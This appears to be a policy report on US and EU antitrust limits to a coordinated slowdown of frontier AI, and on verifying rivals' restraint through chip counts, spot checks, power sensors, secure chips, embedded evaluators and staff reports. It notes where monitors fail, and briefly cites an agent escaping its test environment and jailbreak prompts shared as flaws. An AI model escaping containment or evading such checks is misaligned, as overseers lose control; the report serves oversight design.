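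Public statements can also create antitrust risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival never answers. In 2006, Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, settled FTC charges that it had used a public earnings call to propose an end to a price war. An essay that asks rivals to slow down together might attract the same objection. Amodei's essay differs in at least one important way, since it also asks the government to make such coordination lawful.

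### The safety defence that failed

Developers accused of an illegal pause would want to argue that it prevented a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public.

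The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, and the engineers could not escape the law by arguing that competition was bad for their industry. That argument is hard to distinguish from the claim that AI is too dangerous for companies to develop at a competitive speed.

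Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. The harm from AI could be catastrophic, and most of it would fall on people who had bought nothing from the companies. The scale of the harm distinguishes AI from engineering better than who suffers it, since a collapsing bridge also kills strangers. Other safeguards are also weaker for AI. Engineers already faced licensing rules and lawsuits over bad work, while Askell and colleagues found that law and liability put much less pressure on AI developers.

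The decision also left room to justify some safety agreements. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, so a common test that lets them compare models could make competition work better. Companies that agreed on such a test could defend the agreement as good for competition, rather than argue that competition is harmful.

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* applies this idea to professional ethics. The Supreme Court has sometimes been more tolerant of rules that professions set for their own members. The paper suggests that a body like the American Medical Association could forbid its members from building unsafe AI. To qualify for the rule of reason, the standard would have to come from a professional body, avoid directly affecting prices or output, and correct a market failure such as customers' lack of information.

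The paper claims only that lawyers could plausibly argue for the rule of reason, not that they would win. A rule against building unsafe AI could also reduce output if it kept new models off the market. Engineers would need a genuine professional body, because a standard that rival companies wrote for their own employees would look much like an agreement between the companies.

### Three versions of a coordinated pause

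Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out the most detailed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models met agreed safety thresholds.

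Felstead compares several versions of this scheme by legal risk:

| Version | Who decides on a pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer, under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | An auditor that has a separate contract with each developer | Medium |
| Formal agreement | All the developers, under rules they have agreed | High |

No court has ruled on any of these. The voluntary version is fairly safe because each company remains free to continue, so there may be no agreement. It is also the weakest version, since a developer that stops has no assurance that its rivals will stop too. A formal agreement gives that assurance, but the developers would be committing to limit what they supply, and a court could apply the per se rule.

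The shared auditor is a compromise in which no developer signs anything with a competitor, but one company's failed test still stops work at the others. Separate contracts may not protect the developers, because courts can find a conspiracy among companies that all deal with the same intermediary if each knows that the others have joined on the same terms. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the two hotel decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. If judges applied the same reasoning to safety tests, an auditor that told OpenAI about a failure at Anthropic would create more legal risk than one that kept each company's results separate.

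The auditor could instead hold every developer to one published threshold and stop only the developer whose model failed. This would be easier to defend because each company's pause would depend on its own model. But the other developers could continue with similar models until those failed too, so the company that tested first might fall behind.

Congress could also solve the problem by law, an option not in the table. If it required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't have the same effect, because it is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

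### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it. A comparison of the main ones makes the difficulty clearer:

| Feature of the pause | Why developers need it | What it could show a court |
|---|---|---|
| Written conditions for stopping and restarting | They can tell a breach from a misunderstanding | The terms of an agreement |
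| Notice of a failed test | They know when to stop | That rivals discussed unreleased products |
| Checks on each other's training | They can catch a breach before it produces a lead | That each relied on the others to comply |
| Penalties for cheating | Cheating no longer pays | That they gave up the freedom to decide alone |

A developer's lawyers could reduce the risk by removing these features, but the pause would then be less likely to last. Price-fixing cartels that relied on trade associations faced the same trade-off between staying stable and leaving no evidence.

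Developers can reduce this conflict by each disclosing its own conduct without asking for anything in return. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. If the evaluators publish enough to show that Anthropic has slowed down, OpenAI can take that into account when making its own decision. The information would come from a one-sided promise, and a rival that continued to race would face no penalty.

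This would work only if the reports contained what rivals needed to know, such as how much computing power a developer was using to train models. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep such facts out of public reports. Publishing detailed plans could also create legal risk if the main purpose seemed to be telling competitors what to do. A report on what a developer did last quarter would be easier to defend than an announcement of what it will do next quarter if others do the same.

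### Whether safety cooperation is already lawful

Some of the strongest critics of an exemption think companies don't need one. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, so that work requires no exemption. Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General, who was heading the division in September 2026, also suggested that existing law was flexible enough. According to Mondaq, he said anyone from a frontier developer who had a concern "would get a meeting".

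Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin the work.

These statements are most convincing about joint testing and warnings of attacks, and much less reassuring about a joint slowdown. Kanter also said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to provide safe products, which suggests he would be sceptical of an agreement on how fast to develop them. So Kanter may be right that rivals can share details of a security flaw without special protection, and Amodei may also be right that they would need it to limit the pace of development.

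### The case for a narrow exemption

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he didn't think officials needed to take part in them. His company, Anthropic, had already asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination antitrust law allowed (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

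Felstead's argument for protection holds even if safety cooperation is legal. A company's lawyers may advise against a project they could probably defend in court, because winning could take years and losing would mean triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials have decided not to. Fear of lawsuits seems to have limited what companies share about distillation. Felstead suggests it may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, but the companies could equally have wanted to protect their secrets.

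He proposes building on two laws. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and damages are limited to the actual loss, so the companies in the example above would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The Act excludes agreements that limit output, but Felstead would let it cover them if the companies could show that the limits reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

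His other proposal is modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences for security purposes. Congress could write a similar exemption for sharing information about serious risks from frontier AI. It would protect the exchange of warnings and safety research but not an agreement to pause development, so the two proposals address different problems.

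A narrow exemption for pauses would still require someone to decide whether a given danger justified a given delay. If the companies decided, they could describe a delay that suited them commercially as a safety measure. If a court decided years later, the uncertainty that Felstead wants to remove would remain. A public body that approved each pause in advance would solve both problems, but it would need enough expertise to judge the evidence quickly.

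### The case against an exemption

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use both to keep competitors out.

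Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI. Senator Josh Hawley, who disagrees with Khan about much else, also opposed an exemption. He said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law, since they could use that freedom to stifle competition.

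The scope of the request also matters. Amodei called for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Someone might reasonably accept an exemption for sharing warnings about dangerous models but oppose one for agreeing on when to release new models.

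In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of antitrust experts, whose anonymous answers appear in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from competition law but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Legitimate technical meetings can also lead to collusion, as they did in the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning.

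Another expert objected to weighing safety against competition at all, saying that it might conflict with the *Professional Engineers* decision, that antitrust agencies lack the expertise, and that they could next be asked to weigh other social goals too. The panel was too small and too loosely described to represent the profession, but this objection is important because it also applies to generous guidance. An agency can't make safety a valid defence if the Supreme Court has ruled it out.

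One panellist preferred direct regulation of AI. To achieve a slowdown, regulation would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, whereas an exemption would let Anthropic and OpenAI make a pact that Meta could ignore. The main reason to prefer an exemption is speed, though Hawley's answer suggests that it might not be much easier to get through Congress.

### What the 2014 statement permits

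Woodward pointed to an April 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC as a model for AI safety cooperation. The agencies said that companies were unlikely to have antitrust problems if they shared cyber-threat information in a properly designed way. According to Mondaq, the statement concerned technical material such as signs of an attack, threat signatures and defensive measures. The reassurance did not cover information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

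Much of what AI developers share would fit this model. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards resembles a security flaw, and a description of how an agent escaped from its test environment could help other developers secure theirs. Mondaq also draws a close parallel with reports of accidents and malicious use.

The statement doesn't settle whether rivals may discuss their models' capabilities, how much they invest in training, when they plan to release products or how fast they develop them. Such discussions could affect output and product design. Suppose a developer tells its rivals that an unreleased model escaped through a particular flaw, and that it has therefore postponed the model's release until March. In 2014 the agencies had in mind information like the description of the flaw, not the release date, and the warning would be just as useful without that date.

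Safety warnings are harder to separate from commercial information when they describe a model's capabilities. A rival may need to know what an unreleased model did to understand the danger, but the same facts show how far the developer has progressed. Companies could reduce the legal risk by sending such warnings to an independent body that removed commercial details, though they would have to trust it to leave in enough information for the warnings to be useful.

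### Where new guidance stands

The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, explained how officials would assess joint projects and defined "safety zones" for those unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his opposition to an exemption doesn't mean he opposes guidance.

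In the first half of 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. In July, the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Woodward's remarks in September suggested that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety. The Chamber's experts were still asking for such guidance in mid-November. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December.

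Felstead wants the guidelines to explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states its view of a specific plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both suit a plan with definite terms better than open-ended talks about slowing down. For example, a developer might learn whether officials would object to a particular set of shared tests before running them.

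Neither guidance nor a favourable letter would exempt developers from competition law. According to Mondaq, agencies can say how they will use their own discretion, and courts may find their reasoning persuasive, but an agency can't create an exemption that Congress has not enacted. Private plaintiffs could still sue. A waiver of the kind Amodei requested would therefore offer only limited protection if it came from the administration alone.

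### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. The named plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

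The complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the complaint also cites the July letter in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

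The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object when companies ask the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They lose little by allowing such requests, since American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition. But allowing them removes part of the plaintiffs' evidence, because the July letter asked for government support and Amodei's plan relied on the government for some of its steps.

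The public exchange on 12 September is weak evidence of an agreement to slow down, because none of the rivals who replied promised to train more slowly. A court would need evidence that the companies had committed to a common plan, and people can agree with an essay without committing to one.

The plaintiffs may have a better chance if they can obtain private records. The three-company safety talks that OpenAI disclosed in September could have been lawful, but notes from them that mentioned training speeds or release dates would be much stronger evidence than the public posts. The plaintiffs will probably have to convince the judge that their claim is plausible before they can get any such notes.

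AI subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. In a separate case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available, Legal 500 reports. AI subscribers would similarly need to identify what better service they would have received without the alleged agreement.

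Later events don't clearly help the plaintiffs. They can now cite more definite actions, such as Anthropic's delay in training its next model and OpenAI's September pause, but both companies have given other reasons for these. The plaintiffs would have to show that one of the delays resulted from an agreement.

The companies have not yet publicly set out a full defence on these questions. The first dispute to attract attention was procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, a private process that many consumer contracts require in place of a lawsuit. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse, according to Koenig (2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had denied the request to separate the claims. That ruling keeps the company in the joint case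 for now. By early December, no decision on whether anyone agreed to slow down had become public.

Even a weak suit can affect how companies behave. If the plaintiffs lose because the September posts contained no commitment, lawyers may conclude that executives can safely support a slowdown in public as long as they promise nothing specific. That would protect debate about a slowdown, but it would also confirm that companies take a legal risk if they make the specific promises an effective slowdown needs.

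### The European position

A slowdown that was lawful in the US could still break EU law, which applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU (Hua and Belfield 2021, *AI & Antitrust*). Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the counterpart of Section 1, prohibits agreements that restrict or distort competition. Companies that break it can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. European officials don't have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown notes, in connection with pricing software, that concerted practices or an exchange of information can be enough, and the carmakers' case shows that the ban also covers limits on technical development. Article 101(3) allows some restrictive agreements if they improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition.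 A common safety test could meet these conditions more easily than a pause, because developers who paused would have to show, even if they had an American waiver, that the delay benefited the customers waiting for new models.

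## Whether rivals can verify each other's restraint

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI could lawfully agree to slow down, each would need to know whether the other was keeping to the agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that nobody could yet verify rules about the work that AI data centres do. They thought five years of serious effort would make it possible, based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. Researchers have since tested or designed several of the verification tools, and in October 2026 outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as employees.

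### What a breach would leave behind

A slowdown could limit at least four things, and a breach of each would leave different evidence:

| What the agreement limits | What a breach involves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Thousands of chips working on one model for weeks or months | Power use, heavy traffic between chips, saved copies of the model |
| AI-run research | Many copies of a model writing code and running experiments | Usage logs, many small training runs |
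| Internal use of a new model | Staff or other AI systems using it before the agreed date | Access records, employees who know |
| Release | Customers using the model | The product itself |

A forbidden release is the easiest breach to detect, because rivals can try the product the same day. A large training run is the next easiest because of its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller jobs could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error of some measurements.

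Internal use is much harder to detect, since a small team can use a finished model on relatively few chips. AI-run research may need many chips, but a power meter can't easily distinguish it from serving customers, because the difference lies in what people ask the model to do. Amodei's proposed waiting period before developers use a new model to build its successor would therefore be harder to verify than a cap on training runs.

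Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the work a developer declares is genuine and permitted, and checking that the developer has declared all of its work. A scheme needs both, because a developer that wants to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely.

### Counting chips and electricity

A verifier first has to find the data centres and estimate how many AI chips they contain. Governments can begin without anyone's cooperation, using satellite images, records of power projects and intelligence. An agreement could add a register of advanced chips and their owners, and site inspections to confirm that the chips are there.

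The verifier can then compare a site's capacity with the work its owner declares. Suppose a site runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, which is 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs add up to 65 million, the owner has to explain the other 7 million. But a measurement error of 1% amounts to 720,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running all month. That is too few for the largest training runs but enough for a good deal of research.

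Governments can already count large data centres. Counting them is slow, but a new site may take long enough to build that others notice it before it opens. Counting also reveals where the sites are, which could help a rival choose targets. Baker and colleagues think states might accept this risk, since the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Declaring work and spot-checking it

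Knowing that a data centre exists does not tell a rival what it is doing. Harack and colleagues describe a way for a developer to prove this without handing over its secrets:

1. The developer records the work its chips do and gives the verifier a hash of each record. A hash is a short string calculated from the data. It doesn't reveal the data, but the developer can't alter the record later without producing a different hash.
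2. The verifier chooses some of the records to check.
3. The developer sends the original data for those records to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat some of the work and test whether the rules allowed it. Only the result leaves the building.

A verifier needs to check only a small sample of a developer's records. If the developer has falsified a fraction *p* of them, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a developer that has falsified one record in a thousand. If it has falsified one in a hundred, about 300 checks give roughly the same chance. The number of checks needed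 doesn't grow with the total number of records.

Random checks can't find a record that the developer never made. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer could confirm that only hashes reached the verifier, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not yet built one.

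The gateway would make it hard to take the results of secret work out of the building, but it wouldn't directly detect the work itself. It also depends on physical monitoring to ensure no other connection exists. Repeating work in the neutral data centre is also a problem, because AI computations don't always give exactly the same output twice.

### Measuring the current

Sensors could detect undeclared work as it happens. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached an external probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector learned the pattern of permitted activity (running a finished model or sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted activity, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

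The detector needed no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier didn't have to predict how a cheat might disguise it. In two other 2026 trials, which Kimpson summarises, detectors learned from labelled examples to recognise training. These detectors reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell below 50% for some kinds of disguised training that they hadn't learned.

Kimpson's result is promising but comes from a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. The simulated cheat also didn't adapt to the detector. The method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out something permitted, constant alarms reveal the mistake, but if it includes forbidden training, the detector can silently miss later breaches. And because the detector treats running a finished model as permitted, it would not show whether that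 model was answering customers or designing its successor.

### Chips that report on themselves

Confidential computing, a feature some advanced chips already have, could produce more detailed evidence. Both sides first inspect and agree on a testing program. The developer then supplies its model and the verifier supplies its tests, both encrypted, and the chip lets only that program use them. The chip signs the result to show which program produced it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

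Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the feature, so a pilot between willing partners would be weak evidence that it could withstand a hostile state. Developers might have to replace many existing chips to get a more secure version. Harack and colleagues estimate that newly designed features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, while external devices such as network monitors might take only months of focused work. External devices can also use simpler components, which both sides can inspect more easily than a cutting-edge chip.

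### What the evaluator pledges produced

Embedded evaluators can see plans, internal messages and the purpose of an experiment, which no sensor can detect. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic did so first, with staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

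Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs permission to publish.

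Anthropic had earlier named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

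OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October and has since signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Because METR works at both companies, it is well placed to compare them, if its contracts allow it to.

None of this yet verifies a slowdown. METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risk, not to certify how fast the company is moving, and Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. But a rival could do without those details if it had a signed statement that no training run above an agreed size had begun that quarter. Neither company appears to have asked its evaluators for one.

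Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic offers as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. His objection is strong if METR has to judge everything the company does. It is weaker for verifying a slowdown, because six people with good access could probably tell whether a very expensive training run had started, though they would have more trouble monitoring thousands of small experiments.

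### Reports from employees

Many employees would have to take part in a large breach or keep quiet about it. An agreement could list the breaches that staff may report, give staff a confidential channel to the verifier and protect them from retaliation. The verifier would use their reports to decide which records or sites to check. Baker and colleagues consider such whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people know of the breach and how loyal those people are.

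The chance that someone reports a breach depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in any month, the chance of at least one report that month is 64% with 50 people but only 10% with five. Both figures could be much lower if everyone is afraid to report for the same reason, because the chances would then not be independent.

Employees are unlikely to report that their company has broken a promise of restraint if they can't tell which disclosures could get them fired. A dispute at OpenAI shows how that uncertainty could arise, whichever side is right. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into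 the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### How the methods compare

Apart from the three-second sensor delay, the speeds in this table are rough estimates:

| Method | What it detects | Speed | What a rival learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and power | Large undeclared sites, unexplained capacity | Weeks to months | Location and size of sites | Usable for large sites |
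| Spot checks | False records, forbidden jobs | Days to weeks | Hashes and test results | Designs, no neutral data centre |
| Current sensors | Training on chips declared for other work | Seconds | When chips are busy and with what kind of work | Trial on one chip |
| Secure chips | Which programs ran | Close to immediate | Agreed test results | Small pilot, doubtful security |
| Embedded evaluators | Plans, training, internal use | Days to months | Whatever evaluators may publish | In use, but to assess risk |
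| Staff reports | Any breach a willing employee knows about | Unpredictable | Whatever the verifier passes on | Ready to set up, weak protection |

For now, verifying limits on AI-run research or internal use would depend mostly on evaluators and employees. The technical methods are better suited to training runs, and most of them are not ready.

### Why a check can be more stable than a lock

Secure hardware could enforce an agreement as well as verify it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a small processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could report what the chip was doing or block forbidden work. They argue that an agreement based on reports would probably be more stable than one based on blocking.

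Their argument depends on what happens after a breach. Under an agreement that relies on reports, neither side's chips are restricted, so a state that learns of a breach can respond at once. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that gets around its own restrictions gains more, because it can build a lead before its rival has time to unlock its own chips.

Aarne and Petrie set this out in a model of two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If it collapses, the states race, with a probability *d* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Winning the race safely is worth *U* and losing is worth 0. If *w* is the chance that the first to cheat wins a race that ends safely, neither state gains by cheating as long as

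*U*·(1 − *d*)·*w* < 1

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, the agreement is stable if *w* is below 74%. Suppose quick detection keeps *w* at 55%. Cheating is then worth 0.74, less than the 1 from keeping the agreement. If locked chips delay the rival's response and raise *w* to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08. (The 55% and 80% are invented.)

The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If *U* is 2, the limit on *w* falls from 74% to 56%, though a 33% risk of catastrophe would raise it back to about 75%. Cheating is never worthwhile when *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is one third for *U* = 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*, which doesn't follow from their condition. They acknowledge that the model treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, and that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

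One advantage of locks is that no state can suddenly abandon rules built into its chips, whereas an agreement based on reports could collapse into an all-out race within days. Locks would also be better if a brief breach could win the race before anyone responded. Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible in 2025, because with nearly immediate detection the breach would have to succeed within hours. But no existing system can detect breaches that quickly across a whole data centre. If detection takes two months, a breach that could succeed in that time would undermine their argument.

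### Companies under one government, and states

The US government could help two American companies verify each other's restraint by requiring them to keep records, sending inspectors, punishing false declarations and protecting employees who report breaches. The companies could also hire the same evaluator, although sharing its findings may create antitrust risk. They would have less reason than rival states to suspect a common chip supplier of sabotage. The information they need to protect is mostly trade secrets.

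In an agreement between states, a government may itself be hiding a breach. Neither an American nor a Chinese company could rely on the other country's courts to expose a secret state project, and employees who reported one might face prosecution for revealing state secrets. Harack and colleagues therefore think such an agreement shouldn't depend on personnel alone, though staff interviews and inspectors could supplement other methods.

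Chips are also harder to trust across borders, because inspectors can't examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. States could test a random sample. Aarne and Petrie calculate that a sample of one chip in every thousand would have a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. Those odds might deter large-scale tampering, but Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

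Nuclear inspections are the usual model for checks between states. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods one by one for use in AI governance. The comparison has limits because, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, computing power has many more ordinary uses than fissile material.

The United Nations is still at an early stage in its work on verification. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as independent confirmation of how developers train AI systems, what the systems can do and whether safety testing was adequate.

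American companies could therefore start with a modest agreement that relies on evaluators and legally binding declarations, and add sensors later. The US and China would probably have to wait for external devices that both can inspect, or limit something easier to see, such as new data centres or public releases.

### Detection against breakout

Breakout time is how long a developer would need, from the start of a breach, to gain a decisive strategic advantage. To deter cheating, rivals have to detect the breach and respond before then. Nobody knows how long breakout would take, and Barnett and Scher list the time needed to reach particular AI capabilities as an open research question. The following example compares two methods under invented assumptions:

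- Two equally capable developers agree to move at 0.4 of their previous speed. One then secretly speeds up in a data centre that the other knows about.
- A lead is decisive once it equals 12 months of progress at the previous speed. (America's estimated lead of four to nine months over China has not let it overpower China.)
- Evaluators review the developer once a month. In the worst case, they begin their review 30 days after the breach, take 15 days to confirm it and need another 15 to settle what they may publish, for a lag of 60 days.
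- Sensors on every chip raise alarms within seconds. The verifier needs one day to recognise a pattern and six to investigate, for a lag of seven days.
- The rival then takes 14 days to return to full speed.

The rival therefore responds after 74 days with evaluators and after 21 days with sensors. At the previous full speed, the cheat gains 0.6 months of progress on its rival each month. At higher speeds, which AI-run research might make possible, it gains more:

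| Cheat's speed, relative to before the pact | Breakout time | Evaluators | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 months | In time | In time |
| 3 times | 4.6 months | In time | In time |
| 10 times | 38 days | Too late | In time |

Evaluators are fast enough until a cheating developer moves at about five times the previous speed, and sensors are fast enough until about 18 times. At ordinary speeds, monthly reviews are enough to prevent breakout, although a developer might still find it commercially worthwhile to cheat for a smaller lead.

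The sensor's three-second delay hardly matters here, because human steps take up almost all of the 21 days. Faster investigations and a rival that was ready to respond would help much more than a faster sensor. At the rate in Kimpson's trial, a data centre with 100,000 chips would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so the verifier would have to look for patterns across many chips.

The example makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the breach happens at a known site, since neither method would find a hidden data centre. The second is that the rival can stop the lead from growing by returning to full speed. If the cheat is moving at ten times that speed because a better model is doing its research, the lead would keep growing by nine months every month even after the rival restarted its own training. A rival that responded after 21 days would be a year behind less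 than three weeks later. To prevent that, the verifier would have to detect the secret use of the new model early, but internal use leaves the least evidence for sensors to find.
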